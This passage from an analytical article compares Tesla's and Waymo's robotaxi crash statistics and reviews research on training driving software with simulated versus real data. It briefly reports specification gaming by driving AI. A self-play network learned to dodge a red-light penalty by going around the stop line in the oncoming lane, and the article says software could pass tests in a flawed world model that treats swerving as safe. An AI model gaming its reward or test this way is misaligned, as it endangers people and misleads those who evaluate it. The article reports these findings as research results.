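| Serious injury or death | 0.65 | 52% | 89% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist struck | 0.52 | 59% | 91% |

If Tesla's count and its estimate for human drivers are both right, luck is a very poor explanation for the lack of injuries. At 95% confidence, the result rules out any reduction in injuries smaller than about 67% compared with human drivers. It can't distinguish a 70% reduction from one of 82% or 95%, so it doesn't show whether Tesla's cars are safer than Waymo's, about as safe or somewhat less safe.

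The last two rows are nearly useless as evidence, because ordinary human drivers would have better than even odds of getting through 3.1 million miles without a serious injury, or without hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla's zero for pedestrians and cyclists is good news, but it is not surprising over so few miles.

The injury result is weaker under other ways of counting. If the first-contact rule reduces the estimate for human drivers to 4.6 injury crashes, they would have a 1% chance of having none. If the pothole crash also counts, their chance of having no more than one is about 6%, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Without the first-contact rule, and counting both the SUV and pothole crashes, Tesla has two crashes compared with an estimated 9.1 for human drivers, who would have about a 0.6% chance of having two or fewer.

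Two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles would be a rate of 0.64 per million miles, close to Waymo's 0.67. The match is mostly a coincidence, because with only two crashes the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 2.3.

All of these results depend on the human estimate fitting the streets where the cars drive. Live in the Future cites a Reuters report that Tesla's zones in several new cities covered quieter neighborhoods outside the center. Human drivers also crash less often there, so 9.1 may be too high. Zero injuries would stop being significant if the human crash rate on these streets were about a third of Tesla's estimate. That would be a large error, but the IIHS rate for Austin, 1.42 injury crashes per million miles, is half of Tesla's. Most of that gap may come from crashes not reported to the police.

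Overall, the driverless cars have probably had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers, though the evidence is less decisive than the 0.01% suggests.

### Ten million miles

The 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced on 2 December could change this a great deal. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 29 injury crashes. A fleet with Waymo's 82% reduction would have about five, and a 0.5% chance of having none. If all of Tesla's miles were driverless, as its other figures suggest, another count of zero injury crashes would therefore be evidence that its cars do better than Waymo's, at least on the streets where they drive and by Tesla's way of counting.

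Tesla has not reported such a zero. If the total includes supervised rides, or the early road testing that Kothari also mentions, the driverless distance is shorter. The federal crash reports available in November ran only through September, when the driverless fleet had covered less than two million miles. The public can therefore check the crashes for about a fifth of the 10 million miles. For the most recent and busiest months, it has only a mileage counter that Tesla partly extrapolates.

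Tesla's driverless fleet should soon have driven enough miles for its serious-injury count to be informative. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would average about two serious injuries and have a 12% chance of none. The fleet would need about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than theirs. At 230,000 miles a day, it would pass 14 million miles before the end of December.

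The service is also changing quickly. Tesla expanded its Austin zone from about 272 to 442 square miles in November and to 690 in December, according to Teslarati, and Musk says highway driving is coming soon. The October figures come from cars that operated in a smaller area, for fewer hours a day, and did not drive on highways, where higher speeds would make mistakes far more harmful.

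## Can the difference between the records be credited to the source of data?

The crash records can't show how much of either company's safety comes from its training data, because Waymo and Tesla differ in too many other ways. They also don't yet establish a difference in injuries. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles under its first-contact rule, but a fleet as safe as Waymo's could easily have had none over that distance. The clearest difference is in crashes of any severity. Tesla had about 12 federal reports per million driverless miles and Waymo had 7.4 in the IIHS data.

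### Snow's three conditions

John Snow's cholera study worked because each house got its water from one company, the two groups of houses were otherwise alike, and the same death records covered both.

Waymo and Tesla both use simulation and data from real driving. Waymo builds its simulations from recordings and searches its driverless trips for mistakes, while Tesla trains and tests with a neural simulator as well as customers' video. This overlap makes it much harder to credit the difference between their records to the source of data.

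Both companies also use data from outside their own driving and simulation. Tesla trained its newest vision encoder on internet videos. Waymo uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret scenes far outside its usual training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. The model is too slow to control the car, so it sends hints to faster software.

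The outcomes would be easier to align. Driverless crashes from both companies go into the same federal file under the same rules, so a researcher could count them the same way. The injury totals that the companies publish follow different rules. Waymo counts a crash if anyone in any vehicle was injured at any point in the sequence, because it didn't want its analysis to focus too much on its own passengers. Tesla leaves out the crash in which an SUV was pushed into a waiting Tesla robotaxi, which would count as an injury crash under Waymo's rule.

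That leaves the requirement that the groups be alike, which causes the most trouble.

### Sensors, maps and onboard checks

Waymo's cars have cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. Cameras capture signs and signal colors, but software has to estimate distances from the images. Lidar measures distance directly, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. If glare hides a pedestrian from a Waymo car's cameras, its lidar or radar may still detect the person, however Waymo trained its software.

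Poor visibility seems to matter for Tesla, given the FSD crashes in fog and glare that NHTSA is investigating. But lidar doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid obstacles. Waymo's cars have lidar, and the company still issued a recall because they had hit chains and gates.

Waymo also makes detailed maps of a city before it carries passengers there. Its software uses the map as one more input, and already having the street's layout leaves more computing power for anything new. The map is especially useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. It is less useful when the street has changed since it was mapped, such as when a lane has just closed.

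A third difference is the separate system in Waymo's cars that checks every path the main software proposes. It blocks any path that would exceed physical limits, break traffic laws or risk a collision. This check could prevent crashes without any change to the main software's training data. It evidently misses some violations, since Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. The check also depends partly on training, because Waymo used reinforcement learning to build it. Tesla has published little about any independent check on its end-to-end network.

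Waymo also has far more driverless experience. In the data that Teoh and colleagues analyzed, its rate of reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million driverless miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Experience could explain the drop, but so could chance, since Waymo had only 16 such crashes in 2023.

| Difference | Waymo | Tesla | Probably favors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | Waymo, especially in poor visibility | FSD crashes in fog and glare |
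| Maps | Detailed maps made in advance | Much less reliance on them | Waymo, where the map is current | Mainly Waymo's own account |
| Onboard checks | Separate system can block a path | Little public information | Waymo, if Tesla has no equivalent | Waymo's account, with no published crash figures |
| Streets and hours | Five metropolitan areas, day and night | Mostly Austin, with no overnight service for much of 2026 | Tesla | Human drivers crash more often late at night and in dense areas |
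| Driverless experience | 271 million miles by June 2026 | About 10 million by December | Waymo | Falling crash rate from 2023 to 2024, possibly by chance |
| Pace of expansion | About four years to reach 10 million miles | Just over ten months | Waymo, if a slower pace prevents crashes | Indirect, from the history of Cruise |
| Remote staff | Give advice | Can also drive the car | Unclear | No count of Tesla's uneventful remote drives |
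| Injury count | Any injury in the crash | Only if the robotaxi made first contact | Tesla | The SUV crash that Tesla excludes |

Most of these differences favor Waymo, so a better record for Waymo would be weak evidence for simulation. A better record for Tesla would be more surprising, but easier streets and a narrower definition of injury could also explain it.

### Three explanations for the same crash rates

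The basic problem is that there are two companies and many possible causes. Suppose that Tesla's driverless crash rate really is 1.6 times Waymo's, roughly the ratio of 12 to 7.4. To keep things simple, suppose also that only three differences matter and that their effects multiply:

Tesla's rate ÷ Waymo's rate = D × L × C = 1.6

Here D is the effect of using Tesla's data instead of Waymo's, L is the effect of driving without lidar, and C is the effect of releasing the service less cautiously. A value of 1 means no effect, and anything above 1 means more crashes.

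| Explanation | D (data) | L (no lidar) | C (less caution) | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation produces safer software | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Lidar prevents crashes | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Cautious release prevents crashes | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

All three predict the same crash rates. Tesla's data could even be the better kind. If the data halved the crash rate, while the lack of lidar raised it by 60% and a hasty release doubled it, the ratio would again be 1.6 (0.5 × 1.6 × 2).

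Another billion miles from each company would make the ratio between their records more precise, but it wouldn't separate the effects of data source, sensors and pace of expansion. That would require records from companies with other combinations of the three, such as one that used lidar and simulation but expanded quickly.

### Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, comes close to that description. It relied heavily on simulation, its cars had lidar, radar and detailed maps, and it was expanding quickly in 2023. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company ended driverless operations everywhere.

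One terrible crash is weak evidence of a company's crash rate, and regulators suspended Cruise partly because they accused it of misrepresenting safety information. The IIHS data are a better test. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, 32 of them in San Francisco and nearly all in 2023. Waymo's rate in San Francisco that year was 2.44 per million miles. To match that rate with 32 crashes, Cruise would have needed about 13 million driverless miles in the city, but that autumn it reported a total of about five million across all cities.

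If Cruise had driven all five million miles in San Francisco, its rate there would have been 6.4 crashes per million miles, or 2.6 times Waymo's. Waymo's rate comes from only six crashes, so the true ratio could be from about 1.1 to 6. Cruise may also have driven at harder hours and on harder streets. Still, two companies that both used lidar, detailed maps and extensive simulation probably had quite different crash rates in the same city, and the difference may have been larger than the 1.6-fold difference between Tesla and Waymo.

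Heavy use of simulation therefore doesn't ensure safety. Cruise's simulator may have been less realistic than Waymo's, its engineers may have tested the wrong scenes, or its managers may have released software too early. Cruise's record doesn't show which of these happened, or whether recordings from customers' cars would have worked better.

Other companies provide less evidence. Zoox accounts for 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, ten of them reportable or possibly reportable, but the researchers had no mileage data to calculate a rate. Its service is also easier to run. According to Understanding Robots, Zoox operates between fixed destinations in Las Vegas and has about 100 of its custom vehicles nationwide.

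Waabi would be a more useful case because it combines an end-to-end network with heavy use of simulation. If it ran a large robotaxi service and published its crashes and mileage, researchers could begin to separate the effect of Tesla's type of software from the effect of its source of data. For now, Waymo is the only company in the IIHS study with enough published mileage for the comparison.

### What each company can cite

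In the Axios interview *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued that better AI can't fully make up for poor sensing, because "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much." He said visibility was much worse when Waymo trained its models without one or more kinds of sensor. Waymo also tried purely end-to-end systems and concluded that they weren't safe enough at the scale of its service.

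These are the right kinds of test, since Waymo could change one part of its system and keep the rest the same. But it has not published the results, and poorer visibility can't be converted directly into a number of crashes. Waymo also designed its software for three kinds of sensor, so removing one may do more damage than it would in software designed for cameras from the start.

In its blog post, Waymo also cites its 200 million driverless miles as clear evidence that safe service at scale needs more than cameras. Its cars had lidar, maps and the onboard check for all of those miles, so the record can't show how they would have done without any one of them. Waymo can reasonably cite its record as strong evidence that the whole system works, but not that every part is necessary. As Axios points out, the standards Waymo recommends would also favor a company with its long head start.

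Tesla's best argument is how quickly it expanded once it considered the software ready. It had 181 Model Ys on the Texas register at the end of July and about 1,500 vehicles, including Cybercabs, by mid-November. By December its mileage counter had reached 10 million miles, a distance that took Waymo from 2020 to the end of 2023 to drive.

Understanding Robots, whose author has a reputation as a Tesla skeptic, calls this expansion a credible signal that Tesla believes its technology is safe enough. That seems right, because building hundreds of cars without steering wheels would be a very expensive mistake if Tesla expected them to crash often. But we can't infer a crash rate from Tesla's confidence, since Cruise was confident too.

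The speed of Tesla's rollout doesn't show that customers' data made the difference, either. Tesla started its driverless service about five years after Waymo, when AI methods and computer chips were much better. It also builds its own cars and has expanded mainly in Texas and Florida, while California still requires a safety driver in Tesla's robotaxis.

Tesla also has a comparison that rules out lidar as the explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training data. Its European dashboard reports 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes with FSD (Supervised) than in its manually driven cars with active safety features. Both groups of cars have cameras and no lidar. But a driver supervises the software, so the comparison is between a person with FSD and a person without it. No figure in Tesla's safety reports compares software trained on different data. To show that scale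 matters, Tesla could train the same network on a tenth of the recordings and publish how much worse it drove.

### Both services in Austin

Comparing the two services in one city, most obviously Austin, would remove many of the differences in roads, weather and local drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 21.1 million driverless miles there by the end of June, and Tesla's had driven 2.1 million by 18 October.

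Waymo had 11 injury crashes in Austin, or 0.52 per million miles. At that rate, Tesla's cars would be expected to have 1.1 injury crashes over their shorter distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Tesla's published count of zero is therefore consistent with a fleet as safe as Waymo's, somewhat safer, or somewhat more dangerous.

A fair comparison would also have to match the streets and hours in which the two services drive. Waymo publishes its mileage for small areas within each city, so researchers could give more weight to the areas where both services drive. Tesla's robotaxi report, as Tesla Mag presents it, breaks mileage down only by city. Tesla's paid service ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in early September, and by late October it had extended rides in Austin to midnight, according to TecnoAndroid. Tesla reports night and rush-hour miles for the whole fleet, but a matched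 comparison would require both companies to publish mileage by street and hour.

Even with those data, it would take a while to get a clear answer. Suppose Tesla drove 21.1 million miles in Austin and had 22 injury crashes, twice as many as Waymo. If the two services were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would still happen by chance about 8% of the time. A clear difference would help people in Austin choose a taxi, but it couldn't be credited to the source of data alone, because the services would still differ in sensors, maps, onboard checks, remote help and experience.

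### Before and after a change

Another approach is to compare one company's cars before and after a change. Tesla's removal of safety monitors looks like a promising case for this because the sensors and general method stayed the same. Its robotaxis had 19 reported crashes in about 2.1 million miles with monitors, then 24 in nearly two million driverless miles through September. The crash rate was about 1.3 times as high without monitors, but with so few crashes, the true ratio could be from about 0.7 to 2.4.

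Comparing Tesla's crash rates with and without monitors doesn't show how many crashes the monitors prevented, because Tesla was also updating its software and adding cities, and it chose when and where each monitor left. The monitored mileage is also uncertain. To measure the monitors' effect, researchers would need monthly mileage for each city, with and without monitors, and a record of every time a monitor stepped in. That data still wouldn't show how much customers' recordings contributed to safety.

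Comparing software versions would come closer to answering the question, and the supervised fleet is large enough to do it. North American customers have an average of about 130 major collisions a month with FSD. If every car switched to a new version on the same day and that version cut the rate by a quarter, comparing the two months before with the two months after would usually reveal the change.

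The comparison would still need the software version in each crash report, which Tesla withholds from the public. Drivers might also watch the road less closely once the software improves, or try it on harder streets. And a new version usually contains several changes. According to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), version 15 has a new vision encoder and roughly ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as earlier versions. A drop in collisions after its release could come from the larger network, the internet videos, the fleet data or all of them.

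### Kinds of crash

Crash types can provide clues that crash totals don't. For example, lidar and maps should help most with avoiding fixed objects, while practice in simulation might help most when another driver does something dangerous.

Five of Tesla's first 14 robotaxi crashes (36%) were with fixed objects, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* (2026). In the IIHS sample, which consists almost entirely of companies that use lidar, nine of 736 crashes (about 1%) were with fixed objects. The difference is large even for such a small number of Tesla crashes.

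Part of the difference comes from how the two groups were counted. The IIHS sample leaves out parking lots and trivial incidents, while the Tesla count does not exclude them. Tesla also reported its crashes after NHTSA had stopped requiring reports of most light bumps from other vehicles, so crashes into fixed objects make up a larger share of its total. Remote operators were driving when two of Tesla's early robotaxis hit a fence and a barricade, and those crashes may be among the five.

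A better comparison would use Waymo's reports from June 2025 onward, which follow the same rules and are already in the federal file. If Tesla's cars still hit far more fixed objects per mile, that would suggest sensing or maps explain the difference. It wouldn't prove it, because Waymo has also had years to correct such mistakes, including the ones behind its recall for chains and gates.

Researchers could also focus on crashes in which the robotaxi hit something, since these depend more on its own driving. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The 91% figure comes from two crashes. For Tesla, this approach would work only for robotaxis, since the company withholds nearly all descriptions of supervised crashes. In September, the supervised crashes included four of Cybercabs with test drivers,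 one at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026).

Waymo's fleet may allow the best comparison of sensors. Its vehicles on the Texas register in November included 874 Jaguars and 447 of the newer Ojai, according to Teslarati. The Ojai has 13 cameras and four lidars, while the Jaguar has 29 cameras and five lidars. If both drove the same streets with similar software, a difference in their crash rates would be some evidence of the sensors' effect, though the vehicles' size and brakes could also affect the rates. Waymo would have to publish each model's mileage for the rates to be compared. Because both models have lidar, the comparison couldn't show how a Waymo would drive with cameras alone.

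## What do controlled experiments show about simulated and real driving data?

Researchers can train the same driving software in different ways, keep the rest of the system fixed and see which version drives better. The two companies' crash records don't allow that comparison. In most of these experiments, software trained on human driving became safer with practice in simulation, and software trained in simulation improved with a little human driving data. But nearly all the results come from simulators, and the few road tests don't establish a difference in crashes.

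### World Engine

*World Engine* (2026) describes a method that uses real recordings to find situations the software handles badly, then has it practice them in simulation.

The researchers first train the software to imitate human drivers in recorded trips. The software then plans a path through each recorded scene, and a simple simulator moves the car along that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the simulated car hits something or leaves the road, the researchers keep the scene for practice, even if the human driver had no trouble there.

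The researchers then use 3D Gaussian splatting to rebuild those scenes out of colored blobs. Each moving road user gets its own set of blobs, so the researchers can move a car or change its path and produce new camera images as the scene unfolds.

A separate network then varies the traffic, which can turn one recorded scene into hundreds of variations. It gradually turns random noise into paths for all the surrounding road users, so different noise can produce a cooperative, aggressive or hesitant driver. The researchers can also make a car cut in by choosing where it should end up, or push the generated paths closer to a collision.

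Finally, the software practices through reinforcement learning, with rewards for avoiding collisions, making progress and driving smoothly. Training maximizes the average of

total reward − λ × total difference from the original software

where the difference measures how much the new software's choices have shifted, and λ sets the cost of shifting them. Without this cost, the software might forget how to drive normally while learning to handle emergencies. The researchers also mix in ordinary recordings and concentrate on the simulated moments when the software fails or nearly fails.

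### More practice or more recordings?

The researchers tested the method on nuPlan, a public dataset of real driving. They trained a base version on half of about 103,000 scenes and found 5,340 in which it failed. They then trained it further in several different ways and tested each version on 288 difficult scenes from a separate part of the dataset. A version succeeded in a scene if it drove for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

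| Further training | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Imitation of human drivers in rare scenes | 74.5% | 47.6 |
| Reward-based training on ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Reward-based training on rare recordings | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Reward-based training on synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive practice without the traffic network | 78.0% | 56.7 |
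| Full World Engine method | 88.9% | 47.7 |

The full method cut the number of failures from about 76 to 32. Recordings of rare scenes barely changed the success rate without interactive practice or synthetic replays. The replays nearly matched the full method, but the software made much less progress. A car can avoid many collisions over four seconds by slowing down.

The researchers also varied the amount of real data in the original training, from 12,000 scenes to 103,000. More data steadily improved ordinary driving, but the gains in rare scenes leveled off. The version trained on half the data plus World Engine practice did better than one trained on all the data alone. Extrapolating from the trend, the researchers estimated that matching the improvement from practice would take roughly ten times as much real data, although one of their figure captions gives 14 times.

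Only the comparison with twice the data was measured. The extra scenes were mostly ordinary, whereas a company with millions of cars can search for new recordings of rare events. The rare recordings in the table don't fully test that approach, because they appear to come from scenes the software had already trained on. World Engine's simulator was also used both to train and to test the software, so even with separate test scenes, the software could have learned to cope with quirks of the simulator that don't exist on real roads.

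### From simulation to Shanghai

The researchers then applied the method to Huawei's driving system, which more than a million vehicles use. They trained the base version on about 80,000 hours of driving from Huawei's test cars and customers' cars. This resembled Tesla's method, though these cars also had lidar and radar. They trained it further on a mix of one million World Engine clips and five million ordinary ones.

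In simulated tests of rare scenes on the car's own computer, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5%, those at intersections by 24.1%, and those with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. In ordinary scenes, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2%. These gains are smaller than the 58% drop in failures on nuPlan, but the tests differ, and the Huawei software was stronger to begin with, failing in a smaller share of its recorded scenes. The researchers acknowledge that their traffic network is less realistic for pedestrians and cyclists, which is consistent with the modest improvement for those groups.

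On the road, each version drove about 200 kilometers (124 miles) in Shanghai. A human had to take over once from the base version and never from the version with World Engine practice. The takeover happened when another car began to merge and the base version tried to accelerate, forcing the other driver to abandon the lane change. The World Engine version later handled a similar merge smoothly. If the two versions were equally safe, a single takeover would still have had an even chance of happening to the base version, so this test provides very little evidence about how often either would crash.

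World Engine also can't train a network on a kind of danger that nobody recorded, so a large fleet would help by supplying more scenes to rebuild. Several rounds of this training tended to make the smaller nuPlan network unstable, possibly because it was too small to learn the corrections without losing earlier skills.

### The same recordings with and without practice

Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that imitating 30 million examples of human driving was not enough for a network to handle complex situations. They altered some examples so that the car hit something or left the road, and added penalties for those outcomes. The resulting network was robust enough to drive a real car.

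The 2022 experiment by Lu and colleagues measured the effects of practice in simulation and of penalties separately. Software that only copied their 6.4 million unselected segments of recorded driving failed in 9.7% of the hardest scenes. Software that used the same recordings but learned to imitate humans while driving in simulation failed in 7.3%. Adding penalties for collisions and leaving the road reduced this to 3.7%.

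The amount of data also mattered less when training included the penalties. A version trained on 40,000 difficult segments failed in 3.6% of the hardest scenes, about the same as the version trained on 6.4 million segments. But across all test scenes, training with the penalties did no better than imitation practiced in simulation. Lu and colleagues did not test any of these versions on a road.

### comma.ai's customers

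comma.ai develops openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that works in many ordinary cars. Goff and colleagues trained three versions of its steering software. One copied recorded drives directly, while the others practiced in two different simulators built from recordings.

The simpler simulator estimated how far away everything in a recorded image was, then redrew the image from a slightly different position. It treated the scene as static and worked for shifts of up to about four meters. The other simulator was a world model trained on 400,000 one-minute clips.

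When driving software drifts off course in a simulator, training it requires an example of what it should have done. Goff and colleagues used a network that was given a later part of the recorded drive and planned a path back to where the human had ended up. The steering software learned to follow that path without access to the later part of the recording. The correct answers therefore came from human driving, even for positions the human had never been in.

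| Test | Copied recordings | Redrawn images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average error against recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The version that matched recorded driving most closely did by far the worst when it had to keep driving after its own small errors. The lane tests were run in a third simulator, MetaDrive, so the two better versions had learned something that worked outside the simulators they trained in.

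They also worked in real cars. Over about two months, 500 users made 47,047 trips with the version trained on redrawn images and 40,026 with the one trained in the world model. The software steered for 48% and 52% of the distance, respectively, while a conventional system controlled the speed. This is good evidence that steering learned partly from generated video can transfer to the road. Goff and colleagues measured how much people used the software, not how safely it drove, so the results aren't evidence about crashes. They reported no road results for the version that only copied recordings.

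Goff and colleagues also had to keep the steering software from relying on distortion in the redrawn images. The distortion increased as the car moved away from the recorded path, so the software could use it to tell how far the car had drifted. Real camera images don't have this distortion. They added noise to limit how much information the software received from each image.

### Driving without human examples

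In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving network without any human driving data. They used self-play, in which one network controls every road user in a simulated scene and learns from all of their experiences. In Gigaflow, a simulator the researchers built at Apple, the network drove 1.6 billion kilometers (about a billion miles) in less than ten days, on one machine with eight graphics processors, for under $8,000.

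The simulated world was simple, with eight maps totaling 136 kilometers of road, which the researchers stretched and flipped for variety. They also varied the rewards, so that some drivers were careful, others tended to run red lights and a few were willing to drive against traffic. The network's input didn't show which kind of driver it was facing, so it had to learn to cope with all of them.

The network then beat the best specialized software on three benchmarks, two of them based on recordings of real traffic. On Waymo's benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the network's fault. In its own simulator, it averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents. That figure can't be compared with a human crash rate, because the other road users were copies of the same network, set to prioritize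 safety. The network also received the positions of nearby road users as numbers, so it never had to interpret camera images.

These results show that software can learn to make good driving decisions without copying people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show how well it would drive on a real road. The huge simulated distance may not have been necessary. *CaRL* (2025) reports almost the same score on nuPlan, 93.1 compared with Gigaflow's 93.8, after a thousandth as much simulated experience.

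Even moving to a new simulator can be difficult. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. On one benchmark in the CARLA simulator, their network that was better at avoiding collisions scored 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. It collided with other road users about as rarely as Gigaflow's network did, but it often ran red lights. Of the violations the researchers inspected, 84% happened mainly because the two simulators have different rules for when a car has run a light. In the rest, the car had learned to avoid the penalty by going around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

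Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, so this wasn't an exact replication. The networks made almost no progress in CARLA until the researchers randomly varied how strongly the simulated cars responded to steering and acceleration during training.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to driving from camera images. A network that received every road user's position as input learned through self-play. It was then used to train a second network, which received only images, through the DAgger method. The second network outperformed the other methods in the comparison even though it was not trained on human driving paths, but its average route-completion score was only about 50%.

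### Half an hour of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of human driving data while keeping the self-play the same. They first trained a small network to imitate the human examples. During self-play, which lasted the equivalent of about 63 years, they penalized the software for choices that differed from that network's.

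Researchers tested each version in 10,000 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public dataset, with all other road users following their recorded paths. They compared it with an established method that relied on imitation.

| Human driving used | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Self-play: left the road | Imitation: at-fault collisions | Imitation: left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | | |
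| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 25.0% | 18.6% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 52 days | | | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With one training method, half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more than three hours brought no further benefit. Models trained by imitation kept improving with up to 52 days of data. The value of more human driving data therefore depends heavily on the training method, and a company that relies mainly on imitation has much more to gain from a large fleet.

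The improvement is smaller if we also count leaving the road, which became more common when Cornelisse and colleagues added human data. If few scenes involved both failures, the combined rate fell from 2.7% with no human driving to 2.1% with half an hour and 1.8% with three hours. Each practice scene also took its road layout, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings, so the result relied on more real data than the half hour of human driving. The scenes were short and mostly ordinary, so they can't show whether three hours would be enough for events that a driver meets once in a lifetime.

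### When a world model imagines that dangerous driving is safe

A subtler problem is that a world model trained only on recordings of safe driving may fail to predict a crash. Suppose an engineer uses one to simulate a car on a straight road steering hard into a barrier. In every similar recording, the driver stayed in the lane and the next images showed more open road. Sharp steering appeared only where the road turned, so the model may show the car carrying on safely despite the steering command.

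*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of mistake in earlier world models. Software that practiced in such a model could learn that swerving toward a barrier is harmless, and could then pass a test in the same model.

To fix this, they added simulated driving that would be unacceptable on a real road. They collected 88,000 clips in CARLA, some from a competent simulated driver and some from one that chose its steering and speed at random. They combined these with about 4 million clips of real driving from web videos and 85,000 from a dataset with recorded actions. The simulated clips made up only about 2% of the total, but they included crashes and cars leaving the road.

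Yang and colleagues tested the effect by having the model generate video for 540 scenes from a Waymo dataset it had not trained on. Adding the CARLA clips reduced the error between the requested path and the one in the video by 27%, from 1.18 to 0.86. That test used sensible human paths. For dangerous actions, the researchers asked people to compare videos from different models, and the participants preferred ReSim's for both realism and following the requested path. People can tell whether a car in a video obeyed a steering command, but they are less reliable judges of exactly how a crash would unfold. The model trained without simulated data also lacked CARLA's safe driving, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the dangerous clips.

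The same issue could affect the Waymo World Model, which lets engineers change the car's actions, but Waymo has not published a comparable test. Tesla may have an advantage here because its fleet records real crashes and bad driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes training on simulated collisions and generated videos of rare hazards, because even large collections of real driving contain few examples of either.

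### How far can a simulated score be trusted?

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something in simulation and its real counterpart. The most useful way to measure it is to run several versions of the software both in simulation and on the road, and check whether the versions that do better in simulation also do better on the road.

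Xiaomi did this with six versions of its driving software and found correlations of −0.88 and −0.84 between simulated and real-vehicle results. A negative correlation makes sense if a high score is good on one measure and bad on the other. Both correlations are strong, but with only six versions, the true strength of the first could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. The agreement also might not hold for new software. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions may give misleading results for one that gets into new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

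Other researchers have tested only part of the gap between simulated and real driving. In *DecoupleGS* (2026), the same planning software had an average error of 0.76 meters with real images and between 0.82 and 1.15 meters with images from four simulators. But a similar average error doesn't guarantee that the software would make similar decisions in an emergency. *Cam2Sim* (2026) goes further by letting the software drive through a reconstruction of a real street. More realistic images brought its behavior closer to that of the real car, but the study tested only one urban scenario.

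*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares the scores of eight driving systems on NAVSIM, where the software plans once and gets no feedback, with their scores on Bench2Drive, where it keeps driving and other vehicles respond. The overall rankings had a correlation of 0.90. But NAVSIM's collision score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the overall Bench2Drive score, compared with 0.83 for NAVSIM's progress score. A benchmark that identifies capable software can therefore still be a poor predictor of which system will avoid crashes.

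### Why none of these studies matches Waymo or Tesla

At an average of 30 mph, Huawei's 80,000 hours come to about 2.4 million miles. Tesla's US fleet drives that far in roughly 45 minutes, but Tesla trains only on selected clips, so the difference in training data is smaller than the mileage suggests. Researchers can't reproduce Tesla's ability to search billions of miles for the clips it wants.

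Gigaflow's billion miles are closer to Waymo's scale, but Waymo had simulated 2.5 billion miles in a single year by 2017. Waymo can also correct its simulator using hundreds of millions of driverless miles. No university has such a fleet, and neither Waymo nor Tesla has released enough of its data or software for outsiders to repeat its training.

The road tests are even further from the scale needed to detect a difference in crash rates. Suppose the base version of some software had four reportable crashes per million miles, about the human rate in the IIHS study, and practice in simulation cut that by 45%. Each version would have to drive about 15 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas each version in the Shanghai test drove 124 miles.
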